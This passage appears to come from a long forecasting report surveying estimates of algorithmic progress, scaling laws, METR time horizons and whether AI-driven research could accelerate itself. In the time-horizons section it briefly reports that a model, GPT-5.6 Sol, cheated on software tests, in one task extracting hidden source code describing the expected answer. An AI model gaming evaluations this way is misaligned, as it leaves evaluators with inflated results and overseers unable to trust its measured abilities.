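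For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training text and t the time in years. The equation treats better methods as if they enlarged the model and its training text, at rates a and b. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is a + b. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew 2.7-fold a year, which later writers usually round to three.

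Continuing that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also had trouble separating better methods from bigger budgets, because newer models usually had both. Versions of the equation fitted the data almost as well when progress changed the exponents α and β, so that gains depended on scale. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, reports one critic's calculation that correcting this assumption could make estimated progress up to nine times slower.

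### Newer estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a broader measure of capability. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = σ(s × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and s sets its steepness. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the method can compare two models that have none in common.

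To convert capability gains into efficiency gains, they assumed that capability equals k × log(compute) + b, where b represents the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Their main result is that efficiency improves sixfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times across model families. This result depends heavily on k, which they estimated from only 12 of Meta's Llama models. For example, if two models used the same compute and the newer one's higher score implies a sixfold gain in efficiency, the same scores would imply a 36-fold gain if the true k were half as large.

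MIRI, a non-profit institute that studies risks from AI, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, it found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average of the lines, which the title rounds to 60. MIRI's overall estimate for the next year was a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

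The lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest is for a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, but algorithms had not become ten times better in that week. The method also selects the model that used the least compute at each level, so a model whose compute has been underestimated is likely to set the trend. Individual comparisons also support fast progress, though. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the compute, a rate of roughly 40-fold a year.

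Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, called the method unreliable but agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress. He forecast that the compute needed to reach one capability level would fall 13-fold over the following year.

Two experiments give much lower figures. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual inventions and added up their effects, which came to 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with at most 10^19 FLOP per run, using methods and datasets published in different years from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year.

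| Source | What it measured | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet on photographs | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | Recent language models | 6× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level | 2023–2025 | 16–60× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, at the scale of large runs | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
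| Patel and Han | Small models, methods and data together | 2019–2025 | 1.57× |

### Why the estimates disagree

MIRI measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, which it calls catch-up progress. Projecting the best future systems requires measuring how much improved methods help developers reach results that nobody has reached before. Catching up is easier because developers know the goal is achievable and can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute, though that 3% excludes the compute used to train the original.

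*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports this distinction. At the frontier, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5. Technical progress mattered most for smaller models below the frontier. The paper also found that the compute needed for a given capability differed by up to 61-fold between developers, so no single level of algorithmic efficiency applies to all of them in a given year.

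Data quality is another source of disagreement. Most studies count any gain that raw compute does not explain as algorithmic progress, including gains from better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the name is therefore misleading. Patel and Han tested this by combining each year's training method with each year's dataset. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient over six years, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The balance may differ for large models because small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, while large ones can absorb far more of it. Filtering too strictly also leaves large models short of text.

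The estimates also differ in how they treat post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers teach it to follow instructions or reason step by step. Ho and colleagues left it out in 2024. MIRI's scores include the gains from post-training, but its compute figures mostly leave out the compute used for it. MIRI also scored reasoning models at their highest effort, when they use much more compute on each answer. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times the training compute. Part of that gain came from using more compute to answer questions instead of to train the model.

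Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the choice of benchmark. Many recent tests measure skills, such as using software tools, that developers were not yet training for in 2023, so older models look worse. Developers may also tune new models to well-known tests. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and expect programming tests would have given quite different results.

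In his review for Epoch AI, Ho guesses that efficiency in the full training process, including post-training, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. The lower estimates seem more relevant for projecting the frontier over decades, because catch-up rates include gains that depend on someone else having trained a larger model first. But even the lower estimates come from a period when training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, which may have raised them.

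### Gains that grow with scale

Forecasters often multiply the two kinds of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, starts with 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute, which better training algorithms raise to more than tenfold and post-training raises to more than 30-fold. Multiplying is valid for a fixed target in the past. Hernandez and Brown put hardware gains between 2012 and 2019 at 11-fold, so with the 44-fold gain in algorithms, matching AlexNet became about 480 times cheaper. Applying the same method to future models assumes that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute at every scale.

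Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest efficiency gains grow with the amount of compute used. They first removed modern components from a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Most of the components saved less than half the compute. They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. LSTMs are an older design that reads text one token at a time and passes along a running summary. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level that took more compute to reach.

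Extending those curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale they took for 2023, gave this breakdown:

| Source of the gain by 2023 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 |
| All other changes | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

With training runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. Two changes whose benefits grow with scale therefore account for nearly all of the progress, and much of it appeared only because developers kept increasing compute.

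Their measured growth rate also depends on the starting point. As compute grows along its historical trend, the advantage of a modern Transformer over an LSTM grows about 63% a year. Its advantage over an earlier Transformer stays at about twofold, so by that comparison, algorithms are not improving at all. The historical trend is growth in compute of 4.1-fold a year, which means that the advantage over LSTMs rises with roughly the 0.35th power of compute:

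4.1^0.35 ≈ 1.63

If budgets levelled off and compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, as in Nesov's slowdown projection, the same advantage would grow about 12% a year. A forecaster who slowed the growth of compute but kept the old efficiency rate would be counting efficiency gains that depended on the faster growth in compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows the problem with a deliberately extreme formula. The usual assumption is that capability equals algorithmic quality times training compute, A × T. The paper considers this instead:

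capability = min(A, T) × T

Let A be 100 and T be 10, so that capability is 100. Doubling A changes nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 increases capability to 10,000. A researcher who divides capability by compute would conclude that algorithmic quality had risen from 10 to 100, even though the algorithms had not changed.

Experiments suggest that algorithmic progress depends on scale, but the evidence is thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP and extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have spent far less time tuning LSTMs at large scale than Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap between the two. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily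 than scale does. Patel and Han found a roughly 15-fold gain over six years at a fixed small scale, so some progress does not need larger training runs.

Separate gains can also overlap. Patel and Han's separate gains from data and methods multiply to 44-fold, but improving both together gave only about 15-fold. Gundlach and colleagues similarly measured a 7.9-fold gain from a set of changes whose individual gains multiplied to 21.7-fold. Multiplying the individual gains from a list of promising inventions can therefore overstate what they will achieve together.

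### Algorithms that depend on hardware

Multiplying hardware gains by algorithmic gains also assumes that algorithms would have improved just as fast on different hardware. The designs of AlexNet and the Transformer are among the reasons to doubt this. According to *Resource-Efficient Neural Networks for Embedded Systems* (2020), AlexNet's designers fitted the network to their hardware, splitting part of it into two parallel paths so that they could train it on two GPUs. The Transformer also suits GPUs because during training it processes all the tokens in a passage at once, which keeps thousands of arithmetic units busy, while an LSTM has to finish each token before starting the next.

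Some later methods save one resource by using more of another. Mixture-of-experts models activate only some of their weights for each token but must keep all of them in memory. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate from the literature of a twofold saving in compute, but the saving in money may be smaller because memory capacity per dollar grows much more slowly than speed per dollar. FlashAttention makes training faster by moving less data, without changing the number of operations. It helps developers get closer to a chip's peak speed, so a forecaster who counts it as algorithmic progress and also assumes better use of the hardware counts it twice.

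Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, or the reverse. When hardware gets cheaper, researchers can run more and larger tests, so part of the measured algorithmic progress comes indirectly from hardware growth.

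The dependence could also make a slowdown less severe. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a constant scale. Nobody knows how much they would find, and the period since 2012 offers little guidance because the compute used for leading models grew rapidly throughout it.

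### The limit of one operation

Even if efficiency gains did not depend on hardware or scale, they could not continue at their measured rate until 2100. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it falls threefold a year, the number of years until it reaches a single operation is

log(2 × 10^25) ÷ log(3) ≈ 53

If the trend continued, by about 2076 a developer could train a model as good as GPT-4 with less than one arithmetic operation. That is impossible, so the trend has to slow down before then. The table shows the same calculation for other published rates.

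| Gain in efficiency per year | Factor from 2026 to 2050 | GPT-4's level would need less than one operation by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 50,000 | 2152 |
| 2.1× | 5 × 10^7 | 2102 |
| 3× | 3 × 10^11 | 2076 |
| 6× | 5 × 10^18 | 2056 |
| 16× | 8 × 10^28 | 2044 |
| 60× | 5 × 10^42 | 2037 |

The real floor must be far above one operation, because a model has to take in information about the world and store it. Suppose a model has a billion weights and reads a billion tokens, about as much text as several thousand books. By the 6 × N × D rule, training it takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP, about three million times less than GPT-4 took. If efficiency improved threefold a year, matching GPT-4 would take only this much compute by around 2037. At 16-fold a year, it would do so in 2028. Nobody has shown that such a small training run could match GPT-4 across the range of tasks GPT-4 can do. Ho and colleagues said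 in 2024 that their work gave no compelling evidence that modern methods could make extremely small models perform like much larger ones.

Developers have covered part of that distance. GPT-4 scored just above 20 on the capability index that MIRI used. On MIRI's fitted line, the compute needed to reach 20 fell about 8.6-fold a year, or roughly 150-fold between March 2023 and July 2025. But some of the lower-compute models may have learned from larger ones, which makes the floor hard to define. In the extreme case, a developer could copy GPT-4's weights and match it with no training. A meaningful floor has to include the compute spent on any model that the new one learned from.

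People learn to speak and reason from far less text than language models are trained on, so much more efficient learning seems possible. But Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and thinks developers have mostly given them broader and better data. Most of the datasets in his experiment with Han were selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve such a selection. Text written by AI models might extend the supply of data, but the experiment did not test this.

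The one-operation calculation does not limit what better algorithms could do for larger models. If better algorithms help mainly at large scale, the compute needed to match GPT-4 could stop falling while the best models keep improving. This would avoid the impossible result for 2076. But efficiency gains would then depend on continued growth in training compute, and a forecaster could no longer project the two separately and multiply them.

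## How AI capability responds to more computing power

Effective compute measures only what goes into training. Forecasting what AI systems can do also requires estimating how compute affects prediction error, and how prediction error affects useful ability. Researchers understand the first relationship much better than the second.

### Compute and prediction error

A model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it falls as a power of training compute, C:

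loss ∝ C^(−0.050)

Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by 11%, since it multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05). Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. This relationship held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, but Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero.

Later formulas include a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated this one, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens:

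loss = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The table uses the rule that compute is 6 × N × D and divides each budget between N and D to minimize the loss.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Weights | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.3 trillion | 5 trillion | 1.912 |
| 10^26 | 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.880 |
| 10^29 | 35 trillion | 480 trillion | 1.836 |
| 10^35 | 42,000 trillion | 400,000 trillion | 1.819 |

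Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP lowers the loss by 1.7%. The probability the model typically gives to the right token rises from 14.8% to 15.3%. It would be 16.2% if the loss reached its floor. Even 10^35 FLOP, the most that conventional chips could perform with a year of the world's energy, would lower the loss by only 5%.

The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the evidence. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart, and the largest models in that experiment had about 16 billion weights. The standard error of the floor is 0.03, as large as the gain from 10^25 to 10^26. Theory is little help because *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) treats the cause of the power law and the size of its exponents as open questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

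### The supply of text

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. Their 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model outperformed the 280-billion-weight Gopher with the same compute because it trained on four times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that 10,000 times as much compute needs only 12 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann's rule calls for 100 times as much.

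At 20 tokens per weight, the 100 trillion tokens of usable text that developers might have would support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's. Training on the text five times would raise this to about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, if repeated text were as useful as new text. Under Besiroglu's formula, enlarging the model while training on the text only once could never bring the loss below 1.833. Many developers need even more text than the 20-token rule suggests because they train small models far beyond that ratio to make them cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

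### From prediction error to ability

Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.88 which tasks a model can do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, it jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and fell, or followed no clear trend. The pattern also depended on the experiment. On one test of common sense, performance followed a clear trend in one group's results but was erratic in another's.

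*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a more encouraging finding, that loss tracks ability across models of different sizes and designs if they are trained on the same data. But developers keep changing the data, and much recent progress has come from better data.

Other researchers compare compute directly with test scores rather than with loss. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of open models to draw an S-shaped curve that 98% of models at each level of compute should fall below. On four of six tests, the share of newer models that fell below a curve drawn from older models was within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve. Zhang and colleagues compared older and newer models only at levels of compute that the older models covered, so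 their result supports using the curves for a few more months or years, but not for much larger models.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, by 2.2. A model that scored 50% would then score 69%, and one that scored 90% would score 95%. The study attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute and warns that progress may slow if compute grows more slowly. Its data end in March 2025, so they include little of the recent shift in how developers use compute.

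### Reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use

Since 2024, developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this training with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The scaling laws for loss do not cover reinforcement learning.

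They also leave out the compute a model uses when it answers. A model can reason for longer or try several solutions, so its ability depends partly on how much the user will spend. The supply of this kind of computing has recently grown faster than peak speed. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the capacity of all AI chips sold, measured by their ability to run agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold.

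The difference came mostly from NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which handle long conversations much better than their predecessors. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 for such work, but that the next generation will improve on the GB300 by a factor of only 2.2. In a test with a real model, the GB300 reached about half its calculated capacity.

### If compute growth slows

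METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, summarises ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model it with two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute, E is the compute that developers use for experiments, and F is a function whose form is initially unspecified. The constants λ and β describe how strongly research responds to experiments and how quickly new ideas get harder to find, respectively. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, which fits these equations only if F is a power law. If training and experimental compute also grow together, the growth rate of the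 time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with roughly the 0.45th power of compute, so ten times as much compute made it 2.8 times as long. The power law fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the time horizon levelled off slightly at the highest levels. Most time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

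One forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under that projection, AI reaches a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling off in the data is real, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

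The model's weak point is its second equation, which makes experimental compute the only source of algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers changes the result little, since halving compute growth still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%. But the model excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research enough to make up for scarce compute, which would shorten the delays.

The rule also gives a rough estimate for Nesov's slowdown. If compute growth fell from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, the time horizon would double every 26 months instead of every seven.

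### Time horizons in 2026

Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year. Compute has probably grown more slowly. Spending at OpenAI and Anthropic was growing three- to fourfold a year in 2026, which implies 4.5- to 6-fold growth in compute after accounting for recent gains in price-performance. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, compute and time horizons had grown at almost the same rate, so something besides compute seems to have contributed to the acceleration. Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate, but measurement error is another.

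The best models are too capable for METR's older set of tasks to measure well. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but only five of the 228 tasks are that long. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranges from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts attempts to cheat. METR (2026) found that in one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

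METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgment.

Capability indices that combine many benchmarks have a similar ceiling. Once a model passes nearly every test, its position on the index is very uncertain until someone adds harder ones. One harder test is *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark of difficult work in fields such as chip design, finance and biology, on which the best model scores 12%.

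### Weather, proteins and oil

Other uses of computing have a much longer record. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied five of them and found that differences in computing power explained 49% to 94% of the variation in performance.

| Field | Share explained | Gain from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 73–94% | Error about ⅓°F smaller |
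| Computer chess | 88% | 242 rating points |
| Protein folding | 87% | 6.7 points out of 100 |
| Oil exploration | 85% | 43 percentage points more successful wells |
| Computer Go | 49% | 246 rating points |

In each field, steady improvement required exponentially more computing power. The US weather agency, NOAA, increased its computing power almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. With NOAA's computing power growing 48% a year, reducing the error by a third of a degree took about six years. At 18% a year, the same reduction would take about 14 years.

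The evidence varies in quality. The protein result rests on five data points, and the oil result comes from BP alone, after Thompson and colleagues removed the trend caused by easy wells running out. Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Thompson told MIT News that before buying a faster machine, weather agencies test the effect of more computing directly by running a model for twice as long and checking whether the forecast improves.

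The effects of faster hardware and better algorithms are hard to separate, because users keep redesigning their programs to exploit faster machines. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at world-champion level on an ordinary 1994 PC. A few years after that date, Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat Garry Kasparov.

### Whether scale is enough

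Some researchers expect that more compute, with roughly the present methods, will keep producing more capable systems. Good evidence for this view appeared in late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof holds, it is hard to reconcile with a general stall in AI capability.

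Others expect present methods to stall on work that computers cannot check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models.

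Both sets of results fit the narrower claim that more compute improves ability quickly where success is easy to check and more slowly elsewhere. The low scores are weak evidence of a permanent limit, because researchers choose new tests that current models fail. The mathematical results are equally weak evidence about judgment. All of this evidence comes from years when compute was growing several-fold annually, so it cannot show how much progress new methods would produce if that growth stopped.

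### What a compute figure for 2050 means

If price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, a dollar would buy about 780 times as much computing in 2050 as in 2026. The table rounds this up to 1,000 and extends the relationships above to estimate the effect on ability.

| Measure | Effect of 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|
| Loss, starting from a run of 10^26 FLOP | 2.4% lower |
| MMLU-Pro score, starting from 50% | 91% |
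| Time horizon with the same algorithms | 23 times as long |
| Error of three-day temperature forecasts | 1°F smaller |
| BP's drilling success | 129 percentage points higher |

The result in the last row is impossible, and the test in the second row would have stopped being informative. The time horizon looks more useful, but it is extrapolated from two families of models and assumes that algorithms do not improve for 24 years.

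These problems are manageable over a few years, because developers change their methods gradually and researchers can recalibrate the curves with each new generation of models. Over that period, a forecaster can reasonably expect much more compute to produce noticeably better systems. By 2050, however, the same amount of compute could produce systems with very different abilities, depending on the algorithms, the data and how much users spend on each answer. Cotra's forecast allows for some of this uncertainty by treating the compute that transformative AI would need as a probability distribution instead of a single number.

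## Research effort behind the trends, and what AI could add

Chipmakers kept Moore's law going by spending more and more on research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

Nobody has counted those researchers, so Bloom and colleagues estimated their number from research spending. They added up the spending at 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the spending went to semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired.

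Research effort rose 18-fold while transistor density kept growing at the same rate, so progress per researcher fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. Narrower and broader counts of research spending give declines of 8-fold to 26-fold. If the data omit research by companies that disappeared early, the true rise in effort was smaller.

### The growth equation

Economists describe this pattern with an equation for the rate of progress:

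growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth. If it is positive, steady growth requires effort to grow too:

growth rate of S = β × growth rate of A

For Moore's law, effort grew 6.8% a year and density 35% a year (continuously compounded), so β is about 0.2. That is lower than in almost every other case Bloom and colleagues measured, including the US economy as a whole (3.4) and corn yields (as high as 7.2). Chip research has therefore been unusually rewarding. Progress per researcher fell fast mainly because companies increased their research so much.

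With β at 0.2, each 32-fold improvement halves the progress a researcher makes, because 32^0.2 is 2. A research staff of fixed size that starts out doubling density every two years would need four years per doubling once density has risen 32-fold, and eight after a 1,000-fold rise. The first 32-fold gain would take about 14 years instead of ten, and the second would take another 29.

### If human research levels off

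The same equation can project computing per dollar. Tom Davidson estimated the returns to hardware research in a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. According to *GATE*, he used GPU data from 2006 to 2022 and found that each doubling of research effort eventually yields about 5.2 doublings of hardware efficiency, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. A β of 0.2 implies five doublings, which is close to Davidson's estimate.

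*GATE* also accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work by raising research effort to a power λ below one. If λ is 0.4, the value *GATE* uses for human labour, Davidson's estimate implies a β of only 0.4 ÷ 5.2, or 0.077. Past data determine the ratio of λ to β much better than either number alone. Different values with the same ratio give nearly the same projection while research effort keeps growing, but very different ones once it stops growing. The table starts from growth of 40% a year and ignores physical limits.

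| Research effort after 2026 | Gain by 2050 | Gain by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows enough to sustain 40% a year | 3,200-fold | 65 billion-fold |
| Constant, β = 0.077 | 530-fold | 1.1 million-fold |
| Constant, β = 0.2 | 120-fold | 7,600-fold |

In the last row, growth slows to about 14% a year by 2050 and 6% by 2100.

With β at 0.2, the first row requires five times today's research effort by 2050 and about 145 times by 2100. *GATE* puts current spending on hardware research at roughly $100 billion a year, or 0.1% of world output. If researchers' pay rises in line with output, that spending would reach about 13% of world output by 2100. Human researchers alone are very unlikely to sustain the recent rate for the rest of the century.

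### If AI does the research

Research effort could grow much faster if AI systems did the work. Davidson's report modelled this by linking effective compute to the share of human tasks that AI can perform. Its two most important parameters are the training compute needed to automate every task, for which his median was 10^36 FLOP, and the gap between that amount and the training compute at which AI starts to affect the economy significantly.

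*GATE* adopts this structure. Under its default settings, AI begins to automate additional tasks at around 4 × 10^30 FLOP of effective compute and can do every task at 3 × 10^36. In between, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates an equal share of tasks. Automation raises economic output, which pays for more chips and research, and these allow further automation.

Whether such a loop speeds up depends on the returns to research. Suppose AI does all the research on algorithms and the number of chips stays fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress speeds up only if this doubling of effort yields more than one further doubling of efficiency, which is a return above 1. If the return is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and progress slows.

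Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published two reports on this software-only loop in 2025: *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, and *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden. Whether the loop would cause such an explosion is hard to settle because the estimated returns are so close to the threshold. *GATE* uses a return of 1.25, from a study of fields such as computer vision and chess programs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses 1 for AI training, because both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year.

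Hardware research has a return of about 5, far above the threshold. If computing per dollar doubled, a fixed budget would buy twice as many AI researchers, while the next advance would become only slightly harder. Progress would be 25% faster with *GATE*'s exponents for labour, and 74% faster with those of Bloom and colleagues. The hardware loop is stronger, but it is also slower because factories first have to build the improved chips.

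*GATE* prevents runaway growth by setting ceilings. It multiplies the growth rate of hardware efficiency, H, by

(log H_max − log H) ÷ (log H_max − log H_start)

so growth has halved by the time hardware is halfway to its limit on a logarithmic scale. The default ceiling is 100,000 times the present level. Starting from *GATE*'s initial growth rate of 27.5% a year, this factor alone limits the gain to about 150-fold by 2050 and 14,000-fold by 2100, even if research keeps up with the growing difficulty. For software, the paper gives ceilings of both 10,000 and 100,000 and calls the parameter "highly speculative". At a threefold gain each year, algorithms would reach the lower one in just over eight years.

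### Measurements of the software loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, tests whether the software loop already sustains itself. It multiplies three quantities:

return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to efficiency

If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even without growth in compute or staff. Cunningham and his co-authors measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index. If the return to research is 1, those 15 points must make research about ten times as productive for the loop to sustain itself, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

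The observed gain is smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Going from no speedup to a fourfold one over 16 points implies a productivity gain of 9% per point, but Cunningham and his co-authors consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period, though it appears to be getting stronger.

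This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The table shows the same calculation for three of them, each assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed from 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold a year | 0.4 | about 270-fold |
| 3-fold a year | 1.0 | 10-fold |
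| 10-fold a year | 2.1 | 3-fold |

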